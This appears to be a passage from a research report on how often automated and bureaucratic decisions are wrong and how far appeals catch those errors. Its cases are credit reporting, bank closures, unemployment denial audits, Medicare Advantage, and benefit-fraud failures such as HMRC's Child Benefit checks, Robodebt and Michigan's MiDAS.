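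The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, up from little more than 150,000 in 2019. Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as a corrected file, in 40% of the complaints they received. They gave only an explanation in 51% and returned most of the rest on administrative grounds, such as suspected fraud.

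Errors cannot have increased almost fortyfold in six years. The CFPB attributes much of the growth in complaints to credit repair companies, social media advice and, more recently, AI tools that produce large numbers of duplicate or spurious complaints. It now directs people to file a dispute with the credit bureau before they complain, which should reduce complaints even if errors do not become less common.

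The share of complaints that end in relief is also unsteady. In 2022 TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half, according to the CFPB (2023). An analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen, found that Experian's rate was nearly 20% in 2024 and then fell steeply. TransUnion's rate roughly halved between the summer and October of 2025. A surge in bad complaints could explain some of this, but a change in company policy seems at least as likely, because TransUnion's rate had been fairly stable for years while complaints were already rising fast.

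The bureaus and the people who complain about them disagree on how many had already filed a dispute. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which covers complaints from January 2024 to June 2025, about 90% of the people who complained said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Experian reported a prior dispute at least that often, but Equifax did so in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Some people may have thought that a phone call counted as a dispute, or credit repair companies may have ticked the prior-dispute box for everyone. Equifax and TransUnion may also have failed to recognise some earlier disputes.

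### Appeals against the refusal itself

A few places let borrowers appeal a lender's decision, but mainly for business loans. In Massachusetts, a lender that refuses a small business a loan must tell it about its right to appeal to an independent board. The Massachusetts Division of Banks' *Small Business Loan Review Boards Annual Report* lists six appeals in the year to June 2024. The board found none of the refusals unreasonable.

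Because the notice comes with every refusal, ignorance of the right probably does not fully explain such a small number. The board cannot make a lender offer credit, so a business that wins may gain nothing. Many owners would probably rather spend the time applying to another bank.

A British scheme attracted many more appeals. City AM's *Small firms win appeals* reports that 3,518 small firms challenged refusals in one year, 32% more than the year before, and that a third of them then received credit. The bank that had refused the loan also reconsidered it. The Bank of Ireland UK's *Lending Appeals Process* explains that an independent reviewer checks how banks run their appeals but doesn't examine individual decisions. Fine Gael's *Appeals against Decisions by Lenders* (2015) describes Ireland's Credit Review Office as open to farms and small and medium-sized firms after a participating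 bank had declined or reduced their applications for up to €3 million.

The Massachusetts and British figures don't include the number of refusals, so they can't be used to calculate an appeal rate. They are also weak evidence about consumer credit, where applications are for smaller amounts and software makes more of the decisions.

European consumers can ask for human intervention in some automated credit decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. No count of these requests appears to be public. The GDPR does not require lenders or credit scoring companies to publish one, whereas the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report complaints. A useful count would have to cover both lenders and scoring companies, because the scoring company may have largely determined the lender's final decision. It would also have to separate requests for human review from requests to see or correct data,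 which may arrive in the same letter.

### Blocked payments and closed accounts

Banks also use software to detect possible fraud and money laundering. An alert may lead the bank to hold a payment or to freeze or close an account, whether or not an employee has looked at the case carefully.

The CFPB received about 104,200 complaints about current and savings accounts in 2025. Of the complaints it forwarded, banks closed 83% with only an explanation, 10% with monetary relief and 5% with other relief, which can include restoring access to an account. These percentages cover everything from overdraft fees to rude staff, so the success rate for people with frozen accounts could be quite different. News coverage also affects the number of complaints, which jumped in early 2025 after the CFPB announced several enforcement cases.

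In the complaints the CFPB describes, when customers could not get at their deposits, banks often cited suspected fraud and pointed out that the account agreement let them refuse transactions. They lifted the restrictions after a review unless they decided to close the account. Card issuers that had closed accounts over suspicious activity also tended to refer customers to the agreement, and the accounts often stayed closed. A contractual right to close an account doesn't show that the bank's suspicion was correct.

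A closed account can lead other banks to refuse the customer. In the US, companies such as ChexSystems keep records of accounts that banks have closed, which other banks check when someone applies for a new account. People can dispute these records as they would a credit file. In the UK, members of the fraud prevention organisation Cifas share markers on people they suspect of fraud, and a marker can last up to six years. Many people discover it only when another bank turns them down. They can complain to the bank that filed the marker and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an external body that reviews complaints for free. One wrong marker may have caused several refusals, but removing it might count as only one upheld complaint.

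To calculate a UK reversal share in the sense used here, researchers would have to follow the same group of fraud-related closures from the bank's first alert to the ombudsman's decision. Dividing the ombudsman's upheld complaints by the number of accounts that banks have closed would not give that share, because banks close accounts for many reasons besides suspected fraud. A complaint can also reach the ombudsman long after the closure, so the two totals for any year describe different cases. And the ombudsman may uphold a complaint because the bank gave too little notice or kept someone's money for too long, even if its suspicion was reasonable. The customer may then receive compensation while the account stays closed.

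### Why banks give so little explanation

When a bank suspects money laundering, the law generally requires it to report the customer to the authorities. Telling the customer about the report can be a crime, known in the UK as tipping off. The rule prevents suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence before the police can act.

The prohibition covers the report and any related investigation, not every reason for closing an account. But banks have a fair argument for saying little about other closures too. If a bank explained every closure except those that followed a report, customers could infer from its silence that it had reported them. Detailed reasons would also show criminals which patterns the software looks for. A bank that waits for certainty before acting may let a fraudster empty a victim's account, or face penalties for handling criminal money.

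Unexplained account closures harm customers who did nothing wrong. Suppose a bank closes a student's account after six friends each send her $400 for a shared holiday. She could explain the payments with a few messages and a hotel bill, but she doesn't know that the payments prompted the closure.

Shavell's argument for appeals should apply unusually well here, because most customers know whether they have committed fraud. But that knowledge helps the student only if she can find out what to rebut. An external reviewer can partly solve this, though only for customers who take their complaint that far. The reviewer can examine the bank's evidence in confidence, ask the student about the payments without mentioning any report, and then decide whether the bank acted fairly.

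### The missing appeal rate

No published figure shows what share of refused credit applicants ask the lender to reconsider, or how often they succeed. Many US card issuers will reconsider an application if the applicant phones, but they do this voluntarily and do not publish the results. Mortgage lenders have to report most of their refusals to regulators, but not how many applicants challenged them.

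Disputes about credit files cannot substitute for the missing data on reviews of credit refusals. Many people who dispute an entry have not recently been refused credit, and many refused applicants have accurate files. Even when a dispute succeeds, no public record shows whether the person later got the loan.

Any general claim that people rarely appeal automated decisions therefore rests on evidence from other fields, mainly online platforms, health insurance and public benefits. Appeal rates in those fields range from about 1% for Facebook Marketplace removals to 36% for refused stays in long-term care hospitals, so there is no typical rate to apply to credit. The rate for credit refusals may be very low, because applying to another lender is often easier than appealing. But lenders cannot cite the lack of recorded appeals as evidence that their software is accurate, since nobody requires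 them to record appeals.

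## Random re-checks: errors among decisions nobody appealed

Finding out how many unappealed decisions are wrong requires reviewing files that nobody complained about. Random selection gives every denial a known chance of being in the sample, whether or not the person was well advised, stubborn or aware of the right to appeal. The error rate in the sample is then a fair estimate of the error rate among all denials.

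Suppose an agency re-checks 130 of its 24,000 denials and finds 15 wrong. The estimated error rate *p* is 15/130, or 11.5%, and the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.115 × 0.885/130) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points either way. The true rate is probably between 6% and 17%, which means somewhere between 1,400 and 4,100 wrong denials. That is a wide range, but the appeal records in the earlier insurance example left one of 90 points. The total number of denials hardly matters, since 130 cases drawn from 24 million would give the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

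An example report that the Department of Labor sends to US states has nearly the same numbers, with an error rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 points, based on 128 cases. That margin of error is slightly wider than the simple formula gives, probably because states sample a few cases each week and weight them by that week's denials.

### How the Denied Claims Accuracy programme works

The specimen comes from the Denied Claims Accuracy programme, in which every state re-checks a random sample of the unemployment claims it has refused. States sample three types of denial separately:

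- A monetary denial means that the worker did not earn enough, or work enough hours, in the qualifying period.
- A separation denial concerns how the job ended, for example because the worker quit without good cause or lost the job through misconduct.
- A nonseparation denial covers most other grounds, such as not looking for work, failing to report on time or having undisclosed income.

The department's *Supporting Statement B* describes the procedure. Each week the state lists all its new denials of each type, and software picks cases from the list using a random starting number that the department supplies. Every state must examine at least 150 denials of each type a year, or about three a week. An investigator then gathers evidence again from the claimant, former employers and anyone else who might know the facts, such as a doctor or a union.

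The investigator checks only the state's reason for refusing the claim. A claim wrongly refused for not seeking work therefore counts as an error, even if the claimant would have failed a different test.

The published rates could be too low. The investigators work for the state agency whose decisions they check, so if the agency misreads a rule, they may too. Many claimants are also hard to reach after a denial. In the year to June 2023, investigators had no interview or questionnaire from the claimant in 57% of monetary cases, 49% of separation cases and 43% of nonseparation cases. They met fewer than 1% of claimants in person. When the department tested telephone checks of benefit payments in 1991, three of the four states found only 60% as much overpaid money by phone as in person. If the same is true of denials, investigators are missing some mistakes because they rarely meet claimants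 in person.

### National and state rates

These are the national results for the year to June 2023:

| Type of denial | Denials | Cases re-checked | Wrongly denied | Wrongly denied and not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 1.43 million | 7,469 | 11.3% (±0.8) | 9.6% |
| Separation | 1.41 million | 7,719 | 11.1% (±0.7) | 9.4% |
| Nonseparation | 3.30 million | 7,726 | 12.9% (±0.7) | 10.8% |

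Together, the figures imply that about 12% of denials were wrong, or roughly 740,000 in one year. This estimate is based on re-checks of about one denial in 270. The last column leaves out errors that the agency or an appeal had corrected before the investigator finished. Comparing the last two columns suggests that about one wrong denial in six had been corrected by then. Some of the others were probably corrected later, because investigators often finish within two or three months and an appeal can take longer.

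The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page also lists tables for 2024. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) analyses the 2023 results for the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group for workers. Over the previous ten years, the national rate of wrongful denial ranged from 9% to 19%. There is no national figure for 2021 because only seven states sampled denials during the pandemic, when unemployment offices were under exceptional strain.

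States also sample the claims they pay. They overpaid an estimated 14.3% of benefit money in the year to June 2023, and claimants' appeals would almost never reveal these overpayments.

The rates differ enormously between states:

| State | Monetary | Separation | Nonseparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 25.6% (±7.8) | 23.1% (±7.6) | 36.4% (±9.0) |
| Connecticut | 51.1% (±9.9) | 8.7% (±4.1) | 18.1% (±6.2) |
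| Georgia | 34.8% (±8.6) | 2.3% (±2.7) | 0.7% (±1.4) |
| Massachusetts | 7.5% (±2.6) | 26.5% (±9.1) | 23.8% (±8.4) |
| Texas | 4.7% (±3.3) | 5.3% (±3.7) | 5.6% (±3.9) |
| Delaware | 0.0% (±0.0) | 0.0% (±0.0) | 0.0% (±0.0) |

Delaware's perfect record is weak evidence of accuracy because the state completed only 25 of its 465 sampled cases, nine of them monetary. The formula gives a margin of error of zero whenever a sample contains no errors. Even if 28% of Delaware's monetary denials had been wrong, a random sample of nine would have contained no errors about one time in twenty.

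### Correct arithmetic on wrong wages

Of the three types, monetary denials come closest to being decided by software alone, since the system mostly compares recorded wages with a threshold. Nationally, they are wrong about as often as decisions on why someone left a job, even though those decisions call for much more judgement. In Georgia, monetary denials are wrong about fifteen times as often.

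O'Rourke traces Georgia's problem to its wage data. In a separate sample of claims that Georgia paid, the recorded wages were correct only half the time. Incorrect wages account for 98% of the errors in the state's monetary denials. An employer may have underreported someone's pay, or treated an employee as an independent contractor so that the wages never reached the state's records. The software can then apply the rule correctly and still deny benefits to an eligible worker.

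Normal procedures could not have detected 73% of Georgia's wrongful monetary denials, compared with 45% nationally. A reviewer who followed the same steps with the same records would have confirmed those denials. By contrast, in half of the wrongful separation denials nationally, the agency had spotted the issue but then took the wrong action.

More automation might not help much where the rules cause the errors. O'Rourke cites a study of the department's sampled cases that found that states with more complex rules made more administrative errors, and that automation did not reduce the extra errors.

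The reported error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Investigators found something wrong with 97% of California's monetary denials, but only 26% of the denied workers should have qualified. In most of the other cases, the state had skipped a required step, such as checking more recent wages, but the worker still would not have qualified.

O'Rourke's figures imply that about half of the wrongful denials found in re-checks led to a payment. In another third, no money was due because the worker was ineligible for some other reason or had not claimed the weeks in question. Some workers stop filing weekly claims after a denial, not realising that a later decision in their favour covers only the weeks they claimed. In the remaining 16%, the state could not act, usually because the decision had become final under its rules. The re-check can also help only workers in the sample, and nobody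 tells other wrongly denied workers that their cases resemble one the state has corrected.

### Comparing the sample with appeals

O'Rourke reports that California's Legislative Analyst's Office found in 2022 that appeals reversed half of the state's determinations, twice the rate elsewhere. Based on the random sample, about 29% of denials were wrong in California and 12% nationally. The overturn rates therefore correctly showed that California had a higher error rate and gave a fair idea of how much higher, but they would have overestimated the error rate by a factor of nearly two in California and about two elsewhere.

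The comparison doesn't support much more than that, because the two sets of figures cover different periods and appeal statistics can include challenges by employers. A hearing officer may also hear testimony that the agency never had, while the investigator may have failed to reach the claimant.

Following the same cases through both processes would avoid most of these difficulties. States already record whether an appeal established eligibility in each sampled case, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the programme has kept such linked records since 2001. The department could use them to publish how many wrongly denied workers appealed, how many rightly denied workers did, and how often each group won. This would directly test Shavell's argument that people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

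### Doctors re-read insurers' denials

The health inspector general used a similar method in a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage. Investigators sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and had experts, including doctors, review the files. They found that 13% of the denials were wrong, meaning the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The investigators also sampled 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and 18% of those were wrong.

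Some insurers applied clinical criteria stricter than Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others asked for more documents when the experts thought the file already contained enough. Missing paperwork therefore does not fully explain the insurers' mistakes, at least in that sample.

In 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82% of the denials that patients appealed. Applying that rate to all denials would have overestimated the error rate about sixfold. Appeals reversed 6.1% of all denials, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, they caught only about half of the errors. The error rate comes from a sample of 250 and has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the share of errors caught could be as low as a third or as high as 70%. It would be lower still if some reversals depended on new evidence.

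The inspector general's two June 2026 reports do not update the 13% figure, because nobody re-read the files for them. A new sample would be valuable because insurers have automated more of the process since 2019 and now deny a larger share of requests.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Institutions often hope that checking a sample of decisions will improve their quality as well as measure it. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed benefit claims, provided an unusually good test. It sent a random 5% to 10% of its draft decisions to a quality review team. Veterans who disagreed with a final decision could go to a court, which could send the case back to the Board. Because the selection was random, any difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases in how often the court sent them back should be due to the review.

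Agarwal and colleagues report that David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Daniel Ho and David Marcus found that quality review had no appreciable effect on how often courts sent cases back.

Ames and his co-authors put much of the blame on the programme's conflicting purposes. It was meant to catch mistakes before the court did, but it also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported as a measure of its own performance. Reviewers objected only to clear errors, so well over 90% of decisions passed, even though the court sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed. A stricter standard would have caught more of the problems that concerned the court, but it would also have lowered the Board's reported accuracy.

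The accuracy rate and the rate of returned cases can both be high, because veterans presumably appeal the weaker decisions more often. The experiment is better evidence because it compares similar cases. If the reviewers had been correcting the faults that led the court to return cases, fewer of the reviewed cases should have been returned.

However, the experiment could not measure deterrence. Judges knew that the team might pick any draft, so they may have been more careful with all of them. That would have improved reviewed and unreviewed decisions equally, so comparing the two groups would not have shown the effect. Unlike the Board's judges and lawyers, software cannot take more care because its work might be checked. To improve later automated decisions, a review has to lead to a correction of the software or its data.

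### Choosing the cases most likely to be wrong

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find individual mistakes. If 12% of denials are wrong, an investigator will find that the agency was right in about seven of every eight cases. An institution that wants to correct as many errors as possible would do better to start with the most suspicious cases.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests a way to choose which hiring decisions to review. The method scores each candidate twice, once as they are and once with sex, race and age reset to those of a favoured group, then ranks candidates by how much the score changes. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the candidates the system had harmed. Random review found 6%, close to the 5% expected from a random sample of that size.

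The study's main dataset consists of census records, not hiring decisions, and "advancing" a candidate means predicting an income above $50,000. A second dataset covers predictions of reoffending. Barach trained the scoring model on the census records and gave it sex, race and age as inputs, which few employers would knowingly do. No human reviewers took part, so the result depends on the assumption that a reviewer would recognise every harmed candidate.

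A more basic problem is that the study defines harm with the same calculation that ranks the cases. A candidate counts as harmed if the model rejects them but would have advanced them after the reset, so a computer can list every harmed candidate without any review. The 55% therefore measures how well the size of the score change matches the study's definition, and is little guide to how many unfair rejections an auditor would find at a real company. A candidate whom the model marked down for working shorter hours because she had children would not appear on the list, because the study treats hours worked as a legitimate qualification. Even after every flagged decision was corrected, women advanced at less than half the rate of men.

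The returns also diminish quickly. Reviewing 1% of decisions finds half of the harmed candidates, but it takes 34% to find four fifths and 54% to find nine tenths. One likely reason is that the ranking ignores the direction of the change, so the reviewer also has to check people the model favoured.

Even so, the census test shows why a targeted search cannot estimate the total number of people harmed. The test set had 14,653 decisions, and about 132 candidates were harmed. The top 5%, or 733 decisions, contained about 73 of them, a rate of 10%. An auditor who applied that rate to all the decisions would estimate nearly 1,500 harmed candidates, about eleven times the actual number, while one who assumed the search had found everyone would miss 59. The auditor couldn't tell from the 733 files which estimate was closer, because the method chose them for being unusual.

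A random sample of 733 would contain only about seven harmed candidates. The estimated rate would be roughly 0.9%, which is correct, but with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. When errors are this rare, a random sample has to be very large for a precise estimate.

Comparing the errors found by appeals with those found by a targeted review does not reliably show how many errors both missed. In principle, a large overlap would mean that few errors were left to find, and biologists use similar overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. Agarwal and colleagues reject this approach for content moderation because some errors are easier to catch than others. A glaring mistake is more likely both to provoke an appeal and to strike an auditor as wrong, so the two lists would overlap heavily even if many subtle errors remained, and the estimate would be too low.

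A better design combines targeted and random selection. The auditor could review all 733 of the highest-ranked decisions and a random 733 of the other 13,920. The targeted part would find about 73 harmed candidates and the random part about three. Each of those three stands for 19 decisions, because the auditor examined one in 19 of the rest, so the estimated total is

73 + (3 × 19) = 130

which is very close to the true 132. Luck matters a good deal here. If the random part had contained one harmed candidate or six, the estimate would have been 92 or 187. But the auditor would have found ten times as many harmed candidates as a random sample of 733 would, and would also have a reasonable idea of how many were left.

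## Investigations of large failures in benefit fraud detection

A benefit agency looking for fraud is much like an auditor making a targeted search for errors. Software picks out suspicious claims, and many turn out to be in order. Agencies in Britain, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands stopped payments or demanded money before finding out which claims were in order. Claimants could challenge these decisions, and investigators later worked out in detail what had gone wrong, so the cases show what appeals can do when one fault affects thousands of people.

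### Child Benefit and missing return flights

Nearly seven million British families receive Child Benefit, currently worth £27.05 a week for the first child. The parent generally has to live in the UK to qualify, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it keeps paying some people who have moved abroad. To find them, it compared its records with travel data held by the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, gives the fullest account of what followed.

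The travel data come mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so someone who books a flight but falls ill and does not fly can appear to have left the country. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then searched PAYE, the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax, for signs that these people still had a job in the UK. This check cleared 527 people, whose payments continued. After a few other exclusions, HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible. If the people cleared by the PAYE check are included,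 54% of the matches were ineligible.

HMRC had some reason to consider the pilot a success. Its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about 50% of cases, and it expected the new method to save £14 for every £1 it cost. But three things changed before the full rollout began in August 2025. HMRC stopped checking PAYE records before suspending payments. It began sending an untested 14-page letter with 73 questions to people who had travelled to most European countries. The travel data now covered five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this last change, and did not notice it at first because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before.

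Official explanations for the missing PAYE check varied. An early answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, described it as "inadvertently omitted". In November, Tomlinson (2025) answered for the Treasury in *Child Benefit* that HMRC had excluded it to streamline the process. The auditors found that staff had decided to exclude the check at a workshop in May 2025. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were delayed, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. HMRC had not made any single senior official responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change.

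HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because an employee suspended each payment. But without the PAYE check, the employee had little information that could contradict the match.

Many claimants could immediately see what had gone wrong. *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025), from the Belfast news site The Detail, describes a woman who flew from Belfast to Italy and came home through Dublin. There are no passport checks on the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return. HMRC's letter gave her departure date and destination. She had a full-time job that a PAYE check would have found, but HMRC still asked for three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records. A man who had to account for a 2022 holiday no longer had the boarding passes.

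HMRC eventually confirmed that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the rollout, or 90%, were eligible. Advice NI, an advice organisation that HMRC funds, told The Detail that it would have warned about the effect on Northern Ireland if anyone had consulted it.

### Relying on appeals as a safeguard

In documents described in The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, HMRC officials judged the risk that the travel data would wrongly flag families "remote" and "tolerable", even though the pilot had already produced hundreds of such cases. They expected the appeals process to mitigate any errors, and expected to identify problems at weekly meetings quickly enough to halt the scheme.

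Appeals were poorly suited to this purpose. HMRC stopped payments on the day it opened an enquiry, but claimants could not request a mandatory reconsideration, and then appeal, until it had decided to end their claim. In the meantime, they could only fill in the form, gather the documents and wait.

Managers could not have learned much about wrongful suspensions from the weekly figures either. HMRC tracked the number of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented. It had no targets or direct measures for claimants' experience, and it could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. It counted complaints only for Child Benefit claims in general, and that total did not rise. HMRC has since pointed to the low number of complaints and to the compensation it has paid, which came to £3,200 for 51 people by April 2026. Neither figure is good evidence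 that few people were harmed, since many families would have been satisfied to get their money back and not pursue the matter.

Phone calls were a better warning, rising from eight handled per 100 open enquiries in the week beginning 22 September to 13 a week later. Tomlinson (2026) said in *Child Benefit*, a later answer to Parliament, that HMRC discovered the problem in mid-October. Yet HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week.

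The first press report appeared on Sunday 26 October, and two days later O'Carroll and Butterly (2025) reported in the Guardian that families across the UK had lost payments in the same way. HMRC opened 743 enquiries that week, about half of them without suspending the payment, and none the week after. The timing suggests that the press reports did much to cause the halt, although HMRC may already have been preparing one. The halt also protected people who had not yet received a letter, because HMRC put off about 14,700 waiting matches until it had redesigned the process. It had reinstated payments to 180 Northern Irish families by the time it answered The Detail's questions.

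HMRC then ran a simpler version of the PAYE check on the claims it had suspended, and by mid-November this had automatically reinstated 5,327 of them. It also let people confirm over the phone that they lived in the UK, without sending any documents.

### Why the official count kept changing

HMRC has published several different counts of how many of the 23,794 people whose benefit it suspended were eligible. The middle column below gives the figures as first published. The last two come from a letter by HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026), which gives corrected totals for each month.

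| Date | Confirmed eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 |
| End of December 2025 | about 17,000 | 12,800 | 1,000 |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | 14,000 | 9,600 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 14,100 | 9,500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 |

The count rose mainly because HMRC had decided very few cases when it published the first figure. The Treasury Committee (2026) recalls being told that about 15% of the people whose benefit HMRC had suspended were eligible. That percentage was calculated from everyone suspended, including the majority who were still waiting for a decision.

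Eligible people's cases also closed first, because they replied to the letters or the PAYE check cleared them without a reply. HMRC kept other cases open while it waited for replies, and decided most of those in January and February. By the end of November, 92% of the closed cases had therefore gone in the claimant's favour. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* quotes an MP who took the figures to mean that only 4.3% of the families had been claiming incorrectly. This was true of the decisions made by then, but the share had reached about 40% by March.

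HMRC had also mistakenly counted cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). This inflated the November and December figures by more than 4,000 each. The small rise since March comes partly from people who won a mandatory reconsideration.

The auditors' figures for April 2026 were 59% eligible, 38% ineligible and 3% undecided. The auditors counted 507 people as undecided because HMRC had found them ineligible but reopened their cases after they asked for a reconsideration. Marks's table seems to count these people as ineligible, which would explain why his ineligible figure for the same month is 40%.

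Neither percentage reliably measures how many claimants lived in the UK. HMRC ended the claims of people who did not respond. In January it told MPs that it deemed those people to have left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Some may just have ignored the letter. One mother in Yorkshire, who had no passport, thought it was a scam until her payment failed to arrive. Conversely, some people who confirmed their eligibility by phone may not have been eligible. HMRC believes this easier test is why it found a smaller share of ineligible claims than in the pilot.

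Few of the corrections came from formal appeals. The 507 people with reopened cases were about 5% of those HMRC had found ineligible. The number of ineligible claimants then fell by about 300 between March and July, so reconsiderations probably restored about 2% of the 14,400 eligible claims. In the pilot, by contrast, appeals overturned around 14% of the ineligibility findings, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The phone line may explain the difference, because eligible people could use it to settle the matter before HMRC ended their claims.

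### The redesigned checks

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It looks at PAYE records first, although these don't cover the self-employed. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland. The first form has 15 questions, and claimants answer only the ones that apply to them. They now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month after that before it makes a decision.

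At first HMRC opened only 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every one. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 and closed about 650, and the claimant was ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout and takes the increase as a sign that the exercise still works. The final rate could be much higher, because eligible people probably still reply first.

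Marks also expects lower savings than the £350 million HMRC had forecast over five years, and wants to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period of travel data. In the first rollout, an accidental move to five years of data caused problems such as flagging parents for absences that ended before their child was born. Marks promises safeguards against enquiries into such absences.

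### Robodebt and the rulings nobody had to follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in mid-2015, claimed money back from people who had received benefits. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme had 433,000 victims and that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, about $2,000 each.

The error came from income averaging. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for six months, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is $26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have failed to report $1,000 for every fortnight she was on benefits. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from years earlier.

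Extracts from the Royal Commission's report, published by Self-Employed Australia, show that officials made the problem worse by assuming that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. The commission called this an "extraordinary assumption".

Someone who disputed a debt could ask the Department of Human Services for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites the commission's count of at least 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging. That is about one case for every thousand people affected.

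When the department lost cases at the tribunal's first tier, it neither appealed nor changed its method. It accepted the individual losses but, in the commission's words, "felt free to reject the reasoning". A first-tier ruling settled only the case in question. The Canberra Times explains that an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, and a court could have settled the law for everyone. The department kept sending the same letters to other people after successful appellants had their debts overturned.

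Disorganisation may explain some of this. The New Daily (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key 2017 ruling. She told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions a year per employee, although they had other work too. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), the commission found that the two departments responsible had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior officials.

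An investigation by the same ombudsman in 2017 had not stopped the scheme either. Lawyers stopped it by challenging individual debts in the Federal Court. The government reduced the first claimant's debt to zero before the court could rule. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision, it conceded a second case, which Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato, and the court declared her debt unlawful. The government settled a class action for $1.2 billion in 2020.

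The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended publishing first-tier decisions that raise important points of law or policy, and considering whether to set up a body to audit automated decisions. Publication would have made it harder for the department to stay silent, but it cannot force an agency to agree with the tribunal. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated another group of debts. Two months later the department said, this time publicly, that it would keep applying its own interpretation of the law.

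### Cancelled payments in Australia

A smaller Australian failure concerned the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose benefits if they miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Parliament changed the law in 2022 to give officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment. Nobody updated the software, so it kept cancelling payments without anyone considering the person's circumstances. The ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments in this way between April 2022 and July 2024, when the government paused the cancellations.

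A jobseeker would have had great difficulty finding this fault, because finding it required comparing the code with the statute. The software may have been right that the person had missed the required appointments, and the letter would have looked the same if an official had considered the case properly. The jobseeker could have won an appeal based on illness or a family emergency without learning that the software never took such reasons into account.

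### Michigan's deadlines

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claims with employers' wage records and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire about whether they had deliberately given false information. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The state could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

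Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many never saw the notice. The agency often sent it to an old address or to an online account that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. These claimants learned of the decision when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline had passed. A low appeal rate under these conditions is almost no evidence that people accepted the decisions.

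The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, a few months after claimants and a trade union sued it in federal court. It later re-examined the old cases and, according to press reports, found errors in about 85% of some 40,000 findings made by software alone and 44% of about 22,000 findings in which an employee had taken part. The employees may have prevented some mistakes or just handled different cases, but they left many errors uncorrected. The agency reviewed cases whether or not anyone had appealed, so these rates aren't skewed by who chose to appeal.

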